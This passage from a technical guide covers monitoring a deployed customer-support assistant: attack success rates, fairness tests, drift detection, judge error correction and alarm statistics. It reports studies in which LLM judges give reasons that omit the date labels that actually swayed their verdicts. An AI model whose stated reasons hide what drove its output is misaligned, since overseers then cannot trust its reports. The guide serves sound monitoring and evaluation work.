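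The main weakness of replay is that it changes only the name. If the assistant misunderstands customers who write in their second language, replaying a fluent question under different names won't reveal the problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* lists further limits of the 2024 study, which covered mainly English, two genders, common US names and four racial and ethnic groups. A low net rate therefore shows that names make little difference, but it doesn't show that the service is equally good for everyone.

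### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks on a model that succeed. To measure it, a tester needs a fixed set of hostile prompts and a way to decide whether each one worked. Raza and colleagues take the prompts from public benchmarks and classify the metric under safety. They use "robustness" only for stable performance under repetition, changed conditions and harmless variations.

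Operators can't reliably get either number from live traffic. They can count the prompts that a classifier flags as attacks, but this count includes false alarms. Suppose 2,000 of the assistant's million daily prompts are attacks, and the classifier flags 90% of them and 0.5% of the rest. It flags 6,790 prompts, of which 1,800 are attacks. If the number of attacks doubles, the number of flagged prompts rises by only 26%.

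Grading the assistant's answers to flagged prompts gives the success rate among detected attacks, which may be far lower than the rate among all attacks. The attacks that evade the detector may also be the most likely to succeed. If 1% of the 1,800 detected attacks succeed and 20% of the 200 undetected ones do, the overall rate is 2.9%.

The live count is still useful for measuring exposure, such as whether hostile prompts have become more common or concentrate on refunds. Reviewed examples can also go into the next test set. But the count can't show whether the assistant has become easier to attack, so the company has to test that by running the same hostile prompts against the old and new versions.

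### CLEVER

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates how far an input must move before a classifier changes its label. The method samples points around the input and finds how steeply the classifier's scores change there. In simplified form:

CLEVER score ≈ lead of the chosen label over its rival ÷ steepest change per unit of distance

If the chosen label leads by 2 points and the lead can shrink by at most 4 points per unit, the input must move at least half a unit before the label can change. The sampled points are constructed inputs that no user sent. The tester also needs the classifier's gradients, which show how its scores respond to tiny input changes. Suppliers of hosted models don't normally provide these gradients.

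CLEVER is poorly suited to free text. "30" can't be made slightly more like "60" in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, and an answer about headphones has no fixed set of labels. Helmer and colleagues include CLEVER in their list of monitoring metrics, but they note that it is for classification and found it in only one tool. The support company could use it to test a policy classifier that it runs itself, but not to monitor the assistant's live answers.

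### Similar questions with different answers

A monitor can check robustness without constructed inputs. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares each new input with past ones. It raises an alarm if two inputs are closer than a set distance but their outputs are further apart than another set distance. It also returns the earlier cases so a person can read them side by side. For decisions about people, the same rule tests individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment.

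In the support assistant, such a monitor could find two customers who asked the same question about headphones and got different return periods. But the researchers tested it on classifiers, and using it on text requires a suitable measure of distance. Comparing general meaning can miss the difference between 30 and 60 days, as with semantic entropy, and might treat questions about opened and unopened headphones as the same. Extracting the return period with a rule and comparing only that would work better.

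Scale is another problem, since comparing each of a day's million questions with all the earlier ones takes about 500 billion comparisons. Search indexes reduce this number, and the researchers' fastest monitors handled large inputs in under a second to a few seconds per decision. The monitor must also store past cases, whereas measuring a gap between groups requires only a few running counts. A faulty model may also raise no alarms if nobody has asked the two questions that would expose the fault.

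### Personal data in answers and training data

The operator can check an answer for personal data immediately, for instance by pattern matching, but personal data in an answer is often fine. Suppose 50,000 answers a day contain an address, and all but ten of the addresses belong to the customer who is asking. Counting addresses would then be useless for measuring leaks. The operator should compare each address with the customer's account and with the conversation, and flag only those that appear in neither. If different spellings cause 1% of legitimate addresses to fail the comparison, there will be about 500 false flags a day, which is few enough for a second check.

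Membership inference tests whether a particular record was part of a model's training data. A company that plans to train its assistant on old support conversations can set aside some similar conversations before training, then compare the probabilities the trained model assigns to the conversations in each set. If these scores separate the two sets with an AUROC well above 0.5, the model has retained traces of individual conversations. The AUROC can be close to 0.5 even when the model has memorised a few conversations almost word for word, so the company should also look at the highest scores.

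This metric can't run on live traffic because a customer's new question has no membership label. The result describes the model and stays the same until someone retrains it, so the test is best run before each release. A company that rents its model usually can't run the test because it doesn't know what data the supplier trained the model on.

Helmer and colleagues don't include membership inference in their list of metrics. Their four privacy metrics all rely on judges, which can recognise an address in an answer but can't determine from the answer where the model learned it.

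### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Helmer and colleagues list both as monitoring metrics, although their reference for LIME leads to an unrelated benchmark of the same name.

LIME deletes random sets of tokens from the prompt, records how the output changes, and fits a linear formula with one weight per token. For a 300-token prompt, the formula has 300 weights and a constant, so LIME needs at least 301 model calls, and many more for stable results. Its standard software makes 5,000 calls by default.

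SHAP scores each token in a prompt by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the model's output when the token is added, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added. An exact calculation for a 300-token prompt needs 2³⁰⁰ model calls, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The general-purpose approximation in the SHAP software makes 2,648 calls by default (2 × 300 + 2,048).

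These defaults cost about $0.80 to $1.55 per answer at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, assuming half the tokens are deleted on average and each call outputs one token. A million answers a day would cost roughly $0.8 million to $1.6 million, and the support assistant's actual prompts are ten times as long. The company would also need the probability of a particular word, such as "60".

The method becomes practical if the company removes whole passages instead of tokens, and only for a few flagged answers. Suppose the search component retrieved both the old and new returns pages, and the assistant wrote "60 days".

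| Pages in the prompt | Probability of "60" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Old page only | 0.95 |
| New page only | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Adding the old page raises the probability by 0.90 if it comes first and by 0.59 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.745. The new page's value is −0.195. The two values add up to 0.55, the difference in probability between including both pages and including neither. An engineer can see from this that the old page caused the error and should be deleted.

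Explaining an answer based on five passages takes 32 calls, which cost about 11 cents for a 3,000-token prompt. Explaining 50 flagged answers a day would cost less than $6, and the company could then count how many errors come from each page. However, the values describe how each passage affects the model's output, not whether the page is correct. Prompts with missing passages can also produce odd behaviour that never occurs in real use.

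### Scheduled test prompts

Most of these metrics need inputs that the operator controls, which a nightly test of the live system can supply. A program submits a fixed set of prompts through the same instructions, search component and model that customers use, then scores the answers against stored references. The company can then repeatedly measure exact match or attack success rate, or run name swaps, without having to find correct answers to customers' own questions. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, answering 500 questions and judging each answer once costs about $7 a night.

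The test must use separate accounts so that it can't issue refunds or distort the customer statistics. Each question should also appear in several wordings. Raza and colleagues require this for benchmarks because the choice of wording can change a model's score and rank.

If questions about a new product make up 3% of traffic and the assistant gets 30% of them wrong, they add 0.9 percentage points to the real failure rate, but a test set from before the launch shows no change. A test set can also overstate failures. If the company shortens its return period but doesn't update the stored reference answers, every correct answer about the period counts as a failure.

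Test sets can also be deliberately harder than real use. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI says its offline safety tests use challenging conversations close to a "worst case", often very long ones that begin with bad behaviour from earlier models. Measurements on live traffic show how common a risk is and whether users' behaviour has changed. A 5% failure rate on the offline tests therefore doesn't mean that 5% of real conversations fail. The support company should keep one part of its test set fixed for comparisons over time and replace another part each month with recent questions graded by employees.

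### Log Probability Tracking

Running a benchmark often enough to notice a change promptly can become expensive, at least for outsiders. DailyBench, a public project, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, propose a much cheaper way to detect that a supplier has changed something. It works in five steps:

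1. Send the model the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Repeat the request to collect a set of responses, and do the same at a later time.
3. For each token, calculate the average log-probability in each set.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two sets over all tokens. Call this S.
5. Shuffle the responses from both sets into two random groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least S.

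The shuffling is necessary because the same request returns slightly different probabilities each time, depending on the hardware and the other requests being processed. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference as large as S, the p-value is 0.003 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared how well their method and two others distinguished the altered models from the originals.

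| Method | What each sample contains | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | One letter, one output token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It was much worse at detecting LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, because one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less in the model the researchers measured. The margins of error for the first two AUROCs overlap, so there is only weak evidence that the method was more accurate overall than the algebra benchmark. The saving of at least 1,000-fold is well supported.

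The yearly costs assume one sample an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. At this sampling rate, gathering ten new samples to compare with ten earlier ones takes ten hours. Sending ten requests an hour would shorten this to one hour and cost only about $1.40 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which they had no way to confirm. Of the four suppliers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Many operators can't use the method, because only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned log-probabilities.

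A detected change doesn't mean the answers have become worse. The supplier may have fixed a fault, moved to different chips or replaced the model. The probabilities after the letter "x" can't distinguish these cases or show what happened to answers about refunds. The test can also miss harmful changes. It doesn't cover the company's own returns pages, and a supplier could shorten long answers without affecting the first token.

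The method is most useful as a trigger for other checks. The support company can run it every hour on both the assistant's model and the judge's. When it detects a change, the company should immediately run the scheduled prompts, repeat the name swaps, and have the judge rescore its graded anchor answers.

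## From individual scores to rates and alarms

The support company has to calculate a failure rate from up to a million scores a day and sound an alarm when the rate rises. Both the rate and the alarm depend on how often the scorer is wrong.

### How many flags are real failures

Suppose a scorer with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% runs on every answer. With a base rate of 1%, the day's traffic contains 10,000 bad answers and 990,000 acceptable ones:

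True flags = 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

False flags = 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500

Precision = 9,000 / (9,000 + 49,500) ≈ 15%

An employee who reads the flagged answers will find about one real failure in every six or seven. For any base rate π:

Precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring, reports precision this way because test sets, like the one for StateMirror, often have a far higher failure rate than real traffic.

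The table shows what the company gains from different improvements.

| Change | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Raise sensitivity to 100% | 10,000 | 49,500 | 17% |
| Halve the false positive rate to 2.5% | 9,000 | 24,750 | 27% |
| Cut the false positive rate to 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Score only refund answers, 4% of which are bad | 1,800 | 2,400 | 43% |
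| Have a second, independent scorer confirm each flag | 8,100 | 2,475 | 77% |

Catching every failure would hardly help, because nearly all the wasted reading comes from acceptable answers. The 77% that makes the second scorer look best assumes that the two scorers make unrelated mistakes. Two judges that read the same passages probably make many of the same mistakes.

At a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of sensitivity to the false positive rate, which is 18 here. A higher threshold that lowered sensitivity to 60% and the false positive rate to 1% would raise the ratio to 60 and precision to 38%. *HALLMARK* (2026) likewise found that the best independent tool for detecting invented references had a precision of only about 16% at a base rate of 2%. The tools' ranking hardly changed as the base rate varied from 1% to 5%.

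### Recovering the failure rate from the flags

The scorer flags 5.85% of answers, almost six times the real failure rate. But if the company knows how often the scorer errs, it can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, uses specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate:

Failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

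= (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula as (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate). If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the flag rate rises only from 5.85% to 6.7%. Someone watching the raw number of flags would see a 15% increase and might ignore it.

The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that employees have labelled. Suppose they label 2,000 random answers and find 20 failures, of which the scorer flagged 18, and 1,980 acceptable answers, of which it flagged 99. The estimated sensitivity is then 90% and the estimated specificity 95%, but another sample could easily contain ten more or ten fewer false flags. The corrected failure rate would be 0.4% with ten more and 1.6% with ten fewer.

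With too few labels, a corrected rate can be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of systems that recommend products and films, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. Let θ be the failure rate, p the flag rate, n the number of scored answers, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of labelled failures and labelled acceptable answers:

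Variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

If the scorer runs on all traffic, the 2,000 labels give a 95% margin of about ±1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate. Almost all of that margin comes from the middle term, the uncertainty in the false positive rate.

Dividing the 20 failures by 2,000 also gives 1%, with a margin of ±0.44 points. For the same number of labels, the correction therefore gives a wider margin than ignoring the scorer. Lee and colleagues found that this is common. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two answers is better, would have improved on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

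The correction is still useful because the company can label 2,000 answers once, which costs about $2,000 at the earlier rate of $1 each, and reuse those labels to correct each new day's flags. An error in the estimated false positive rate also shifts every day's result by nearly the same amount, so it mostly cancels out when the company compares days. If the formula uses a false positive rate of 5.5% instead of 5%, a doubling of failures still shows up as a rise of 1.0 percentage point.

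### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labelled sample but doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures by how much the scorer overstates the failure rate in the sample and subtracts that from the flag rate on all traffic. In the sample of 2,000, the scorer raised 99 false flags and missed two failures:

Overstatement = (99 − 2) / 2,000 = 4.85%

Failure rate = 5.85% − 4.85% = 1.00%

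Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also examine PPI++, a refinement that starts from the failure rate among the labelled answers and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the flag rates in traffic and in the sample. λ is small for a weak scorer, about 0.15 in this example.

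The table compares the methods when the labels are new and when the failure rate has risen to 3% since employees made the labels. For both columns, we assume that the scorer runs on all traffic and that its error rates stay the same.

| Method | 95% margin with 2,000 new labels | Estimate from old labels when the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±0.44 points | 1.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.1 points | 3.0% |
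| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.96 points | 2.7% |
| PPI++ | ±0.41 points | 1.3% |

PPI++ gives the most precise estimates when the labels are new, but with old labels its estimates barely move when the failure rate changes. Rogan–Gladen is the least precise method, but it follows the change because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common failures are. Lee and colleagues make the same argument for Rogan–Gladen.

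The company can also choose more carefully which answers to label. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that random labelling is inefficient when failures are rare. If employees label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged answers, and the company weights the two groups by their shares of traffic, the margin falls to about ±0.23 points. Random labelling would need more than 7,000 labels to reach that margin. The 1,000 unflagged answers will contain only about one failure, so the company should pool several weeks of labels before relying on the margin.

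None of the formulas works for a scorer whose flags carry no information. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 scripted conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. With no flags, the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes 0/0. The judge's written comments had often mentioned such problems, but the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

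### When the scorer's errors change with the model

The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but replacing the assistant's model can change both. Suppose the new model fails just as often but writes longer answers, and the scorer's false positive rate rises from 5% to 6%. The flag rate becomes 6.84%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 2.2%. The company might then withdraw a model that is no worse than the old one.

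The error can also hide an improvement. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, works through an example with a support agent. A change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%, a real gain of 2.0 points. The judge passes 90% of good answers and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. If these rates hold for both versions, the gain shrinks to 1.7 points but keeps its sign. Now suppose that the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers:

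Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The real gain of 2.0 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Schultzberg defines sensitivity as the share of good answers that the judge passes, so the three-point loss of sensitivity here means the judge wrongly flags three more of every hundred good answers. Scoring more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

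*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on exam questions, but estimated the judge's error rates from only one model's answers. On biology questions, the corrected comparison confidently favoured the less accurate model. The quantity to check is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this quantity, a mismatch in the judge's error rates between models has a much larger effect when the judge is weak.

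Rescoring the judge's anchors does not solve this problem, because they contain no answers from the new model. Checking the error rates directly takes a lot of labelling, since reliably detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 6% requires about 8,000 labelled acceptable answers from each model. After a change of model, the company should instead estimate the failure rate from newly labelled flagged and unflagged answers, because that estimate doesn't require the scorer's error rates.

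Even an accurate comparison of scores may not predict what users do. Schultzberg compared a judge's clarity scores with clicks for 183 changes to news headlines. After measurement noise was removed, differences in score explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, so Schultzberg's decision rule sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

### Why daily significance tests raise false alarms

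An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the company runs it once. If the company tests each day's flag rate against the normal rate, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Over a year, the company should expect about 18 false alarms.

Testing after every new score is also unreliable. Li ran an ordinary test on the most recent scores each time a new one arrived, using data in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. In runs that did include a change, it raised an alarm before the change in a quarter of runs on one dataset and a sixth on the other.

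The company could divide the 5% by 365 and use the result as its daily level, which would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%. But each day's test would still use only that day's data, so a small, lasting rise could go undetected for a long time.

### CUSUM step by step

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that adds up evidence over time. To watch for a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the company would do the following:

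1. Calculate the normal flag rate, 5.85%, and the flag rate after the rise, 6.7%.
2. Start a running total S at 0.
3. After each flagged answer, add ln(0.067/0.0585), or about 0.136. After each unflagged answer, add ln(0.933/0.9415), or about −0.009.
4. Whenever S falls below 0, set it back to 0.
5. Raise an alarm when S reaches a threshold, here 9.2.

In normal traffic, the small subtractions outweigh the additions, so S stays near 0. After the rise, S gains about 0.00063 per answer on average. The expected delay is roughly the threshold divided by this gain:

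9.2 / 0.00063 ≈ 14,600 scored answers

With an error-free scorer, a flag would add 0.693 and an unflagged answer would subtract 0.010. The average gain would be 0.0039, so the delay would be about 2,400 answers. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses the same rule, dividing a threshold of ln 100 by an average gain of 0.05 to get a delay of 92 observations.

A 1% sample provides about 417 scores an hour, which gives the following delays for different scorers.

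| Sensitivity / false positive rate | Scored answers needed | Delay at a 1% sample | Delay on all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 2,400 | 6 hours | 3 minutes |
| 90% / 5% | 14,600 | 35 hours | 21 minutes |
| 100% / 5% | 12,000 | 29 hours | 17 minutes |
| 90% / 1% | 4,900 | 12 hours | 7 minutes |

Here too, reducing false positives helps much more than catching the last few failures.

The threshold of 9.2 is the natural logarithm of about 10,000. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a threshold guarantees an average of at least 10,000 observations before a false alarm. This lower bound equals one day of answers at a 1% sample. If the answers are independent, a standard approximation puts the average at about 16 million answers, or four and a half years. The company could therefore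 lower the threshold to 6. False alarms would then come about every two months, and the delay would fall from 35 to 23 hours.

CUSUM works best for changes at least as large as the one it is set up to find. If the failure rate jumped to 5%, the alarm would come after about five hours. But if the failure rate among refund answers, which make up 5% of traffic, doubled from 4% to 8%, the overall rate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.2%. S would still drift downwards on average, so an alarm would be very unlikely.

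A separate CUSUM for refunds would need about 1,400 scored refund answers, which would take between six and seven hours to collect if the company scores 10% of refund answers. In Li's tests, separate monitors detected a slight drop in quality in a single topic that a monitor pooling all topics never detected. Each additional monitor can produce its own false alarms, so the company should raise the thresholds as it adds monitors.

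### Anytime-valid tests

An anytime-valid test lets the company look at the results after every answer without increasing the chance of a false alarm. The usual version works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Before each score arrives, choose a bet size λ using only earlier scores.
3. After the score arrives, multiply the stake by 1 + λ(x − 0.0585), where x is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 for an unflagged one.
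4. Raise an alarm if the stake ever reaches 1/α. For α = 5%, that is 20.

If the flag rate is still 5.85%, the bets are fair, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the company keeps checking. In Li's tests, a method of this kind raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged runs.

With λ = 0.154, a flag multiplies the stake by 1.145 and an unflagged answer multiplies it by 0.991. The logarithms of these multipliers, 0.136 and −0.009, are the amounts CUSUM adds. CUSUM resets to 0 whenever its total would fall below 0, but the stake can keep shrinking. After 10,000 normal answers, it will typically have shrunk to about 1/400, and it must recover from there before it can raise an alarm.

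Zhou and colleagues avoid this by starting a new bet with a stake of 1 at every answer. Taking the largest stake at each moment gives CUSUM, which detects changes faster after a long quiet period but has a weaker guarantee. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm doesn't automatically apply to the largest of many restarted bets. The company is guaranteed only a minimum average time between false alarms.

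Betting also lets the monitor change what it looks for. In Zhou and colleagues' system, a language model can read recent records, suggest what may have changed, and bet that the difference will appear in later records. On three real datasets, including one from a tool that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors found changes faster than fixed monitors with the same false alarm rate. The support company might discover that more answers mention opened packaging, even though nobody had thought to count those answers.

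*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should ignore changes that do not make the model's results worse. An alarm based on flags can't distinguish new failures from new false flags. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many automatic labels with a few true ones to calculate an anytime-valid lower limit on the error rate. The alarm sounds only when that limit exceeds the normal error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

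### Live traffic as a dependent sequence

All of these delays and false alarm rates assume that the answers are independent. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that they are not, because users react to earlier answers, tools feed their results back into the conversation, and document collections change. Xie therefore treats each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback, all of which may depend on everything that came before.

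From this, Xie derives three tasks for the operator: recording whole sequences of interactions, using statistical guarantees that hold when the data are dependent, and running alarms that detect lasting changes. Xie also distinguishes a model's confidence in one answer from the validity of a procedure over the whole stream. After an alarm, the operator may have to re-estimate the scorer's error rates, because the old ones may no longer apply. The paper is a short discussion without experiments, so it supports this framing of the problem but does not show that any particular alarm works on live traffic.

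Even moderate dependence between answers can make false alarms much more common. Suppose the company samples whole conversations of five answers, and the flags within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the flag count is then 1.8 times what it would be if the answers were independent. By the same approximation as before, the average time between false alarms at a threshold of 9.2 falls from four and a half years to about seven weeks. Sampling single answers at random largely avoids this problem, but a delivery strike or a faulty returns page would still affect many customers at once.

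*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested an anytime-valid alarm on forecasts of weather, traffic and electricity data. All 135 runs on data without added errors raised an alarm, when about 7 would have been expected if the alarm's assumptions had held. Some of these alarms may have reflected real changes in the data, but the complete system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. The alarm on its own did so in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent scores. Although the study did not test language models, it shows that an alarm with a mathematical guarantee still needs to be tested in practice. The support company should replay several months of old scores from periods without known faults, count the alarms and raise the threshold if there are too many.

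### Detecting an invented claim while the model writes

The same methods can work within a single answer or task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a system that scores an agent's work after each step. The system divides the likelihood of the scores so far in a failed run by their likelihood in a successful run, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. In its exact form, the method raises false alarms in at most a share α of successful runs.

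*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the idea to single tokens. The study used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, 943 of which contained invented or unsupported text, and measured how many tokens passed between the start of that text and the alarm. The thresholds allowed one false alarm per 100 correct tokens on average.

The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to catch a case, compared with 31 for a simple linear classifier, but they caught fewer than a third of the cases. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from better scores for single tokens, and about a quarter came from adding up evidence over time.

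In theory, a perfect detector using the same information would need about 1.3 tokens. Itkin obtained this figure from the CUSUM delay rule, dividing ln 100 by the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. The calculation treats tokens as independent, so the real minimum is probably higher.

These detectors are too slow and too unreliable for the support assistant. An unsupported passage in the dataset lasted about 11 tokens on average, so a typical alarm would come only after the passage had ended. Answers were about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens would interrupt many correct answers. The company should instead check each complete sentence that states a return period before showing it.

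## Whether people can interpret the results and act on them

An alarm is of little use if the person on duty can't work out from it what has gone wrong. A result is interpretable if that person can answer four questions:

1. What did the metric count?
2. What value is acceptable?
3. Where does the failure lie?
4. What should someone do next?

The table applies these questions to four results that the support company might see on a Monday morning.

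| Result | What the metric counted | Acceptable value | Where the failure lies | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity up 8% | How unlikely the model found its own words | None | Unknown, if there is one | Unclear |
| Groundedness at 0.91 | The supported share of claims, or of answers | Depends on the judge's usual errors | Unknown without a list of claims | Read the lowest-scoring answers |
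| Probe score of 0.7 | How far one answer's activations resemble those of known failures | Below a threshold set on the company's own traffic | One answer | Send it to a judge |
| "Three answers quoted a refund rule absent from the documents" | Answers with an unsupported refund rule | Zero, or a limit the company sets | Three answers, one rule | Check the rule and write to the customers |

People can't tell from an 8% rise in perplexity alone whether the cause is customers asking about a new product, a change the supplier made to the model, or a new greeting for the assistant.

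A groundedness of 0.91 could mean that 9% of answers have no support, perhaps because the search fails on one topic. It could also mean that nearly every answer has one unsupported claim in eleven, which would suggest a problem with the assistant's instructions. The judge's mistakes also affect the score. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, an assistant whose claims were all supported would score 0.95.

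A probe's score can overstate the chance of failure when failures are rarer in production than in its training data. Suppose half the training examples were failures, but only 1% of live answers are. A score of 0.7 looks like a 70% chance of failure, but if nothing else differs, the odds of failure are 0.7/0.3 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.024, so the chance is just over 2%.

The sentence about the refund rule is the only result that answers all four questions, but it omits the sample size. If the three answers came from a 1% sample, the day's traffic probably contained about 300 such answers, though the number could be anywhere from 60 to 880. A good report therefore gives the count, the sample size and the answers themselves.

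### A change in a proxy

Even a result that people understand may measure only a proxy. Suppose the company tells its assistant to be friendlier, and groundedness falls from 0.94 to 0.91. Answers used to contain five claims on average, of which 4.7 were supported. Now a fifth of answers also include a remark such as "Most customers find returns easy", which no passage supports. These remarks account for the whole fall, and the assistant quotes the wrong return period no more often than before. When a page goes out of date, however, groundedness stays the same while more customers get wrong answers.

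Monitoring tools mostly detect visible changes, such as shifts in a model's inputs or outputs. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, many of the 94 sources monitored these shifts, but only two monitored concept drift, a change in the relationship between the input and the correct output. For example, when a company shortens its return period, customers ask the same question as before but the correct answer is different.

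### Checking a proxy against labels and outcomes

Naveed and colleagues recommend comparing a sample of flagged and unflagged cases with later evidence, such as expert reviews, delayed labels or incidents. The support company could do this in five steps:

1. Define the property in words that employees can apply, such as "the answer states a return or refund rule that is not in force".
2. Sample answers from the whole range of proxy scores, including high ones.
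3. Have employees grade them against the current policy without seeing the scores.
4. Calculate the failure rate in each range of scores.
5. Repeat this after each change to the assistant, and check whether the proxy and the failure rate moved together.

Suppose step 4 gives these results for groundedness.

| Groundedness score | Share of answers | Failure rate | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
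| Below 0.5 | 3% | 12% | 3,600 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20% | 2% | 4,000 |
| Above 0.9 | 77% | 0.3% | 2,310 |

The score is useful for choosing answers to review, since low-scoring answers fail 40 times as often as high-scoring ones. But 23% of failures are among the highest-scoring answers, which nobody would normally read. A proxy can also pass step 4 and fail step 5, as groundedness would after the change to a friendlier tone.

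Teams can also check a metric against outcomes. If the returns department refuses 6% of returns that follow a flagged answer and 1% of those that follow an unflagged one, the flags predict refusals, which matter to customers. Where no labels or outcomes exist, Naveed and colleagues suggest comparing several metrics. Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence, because two judges that read the same outdated page will agree.

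### Whether a judge's reason explains its score

Many judges output a reason with each score. The reason may have little to do with how the judge produced the score, so it may not show where the failure lies.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. For creative writing, the swap changed the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points, and the other five models' rates by 9 to 31 points. Four of the six never mentioned the dates in their reasons, and the other two did so in 1% and 5% of cases.

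A label could still influence a judge's verdict when the judge mentioned it in its reasons. With factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same measures, found no reasons that mentioned the labels. Each test used only 100 pairs of texts, and the judges are now old, so newer ones may behave differently. The support company should still remove the customer's name and the model's name from what its judge reads.

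False labels may affect a judge's verdicts less if it has to record its evidence before scoring. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small judge models compare summaries, first with false labels about who wrote them and then with true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when the labels changed. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped. In a third version, the judges wrote notes with quotations from the texts, then had to score from those notes alone, without editing them. They changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

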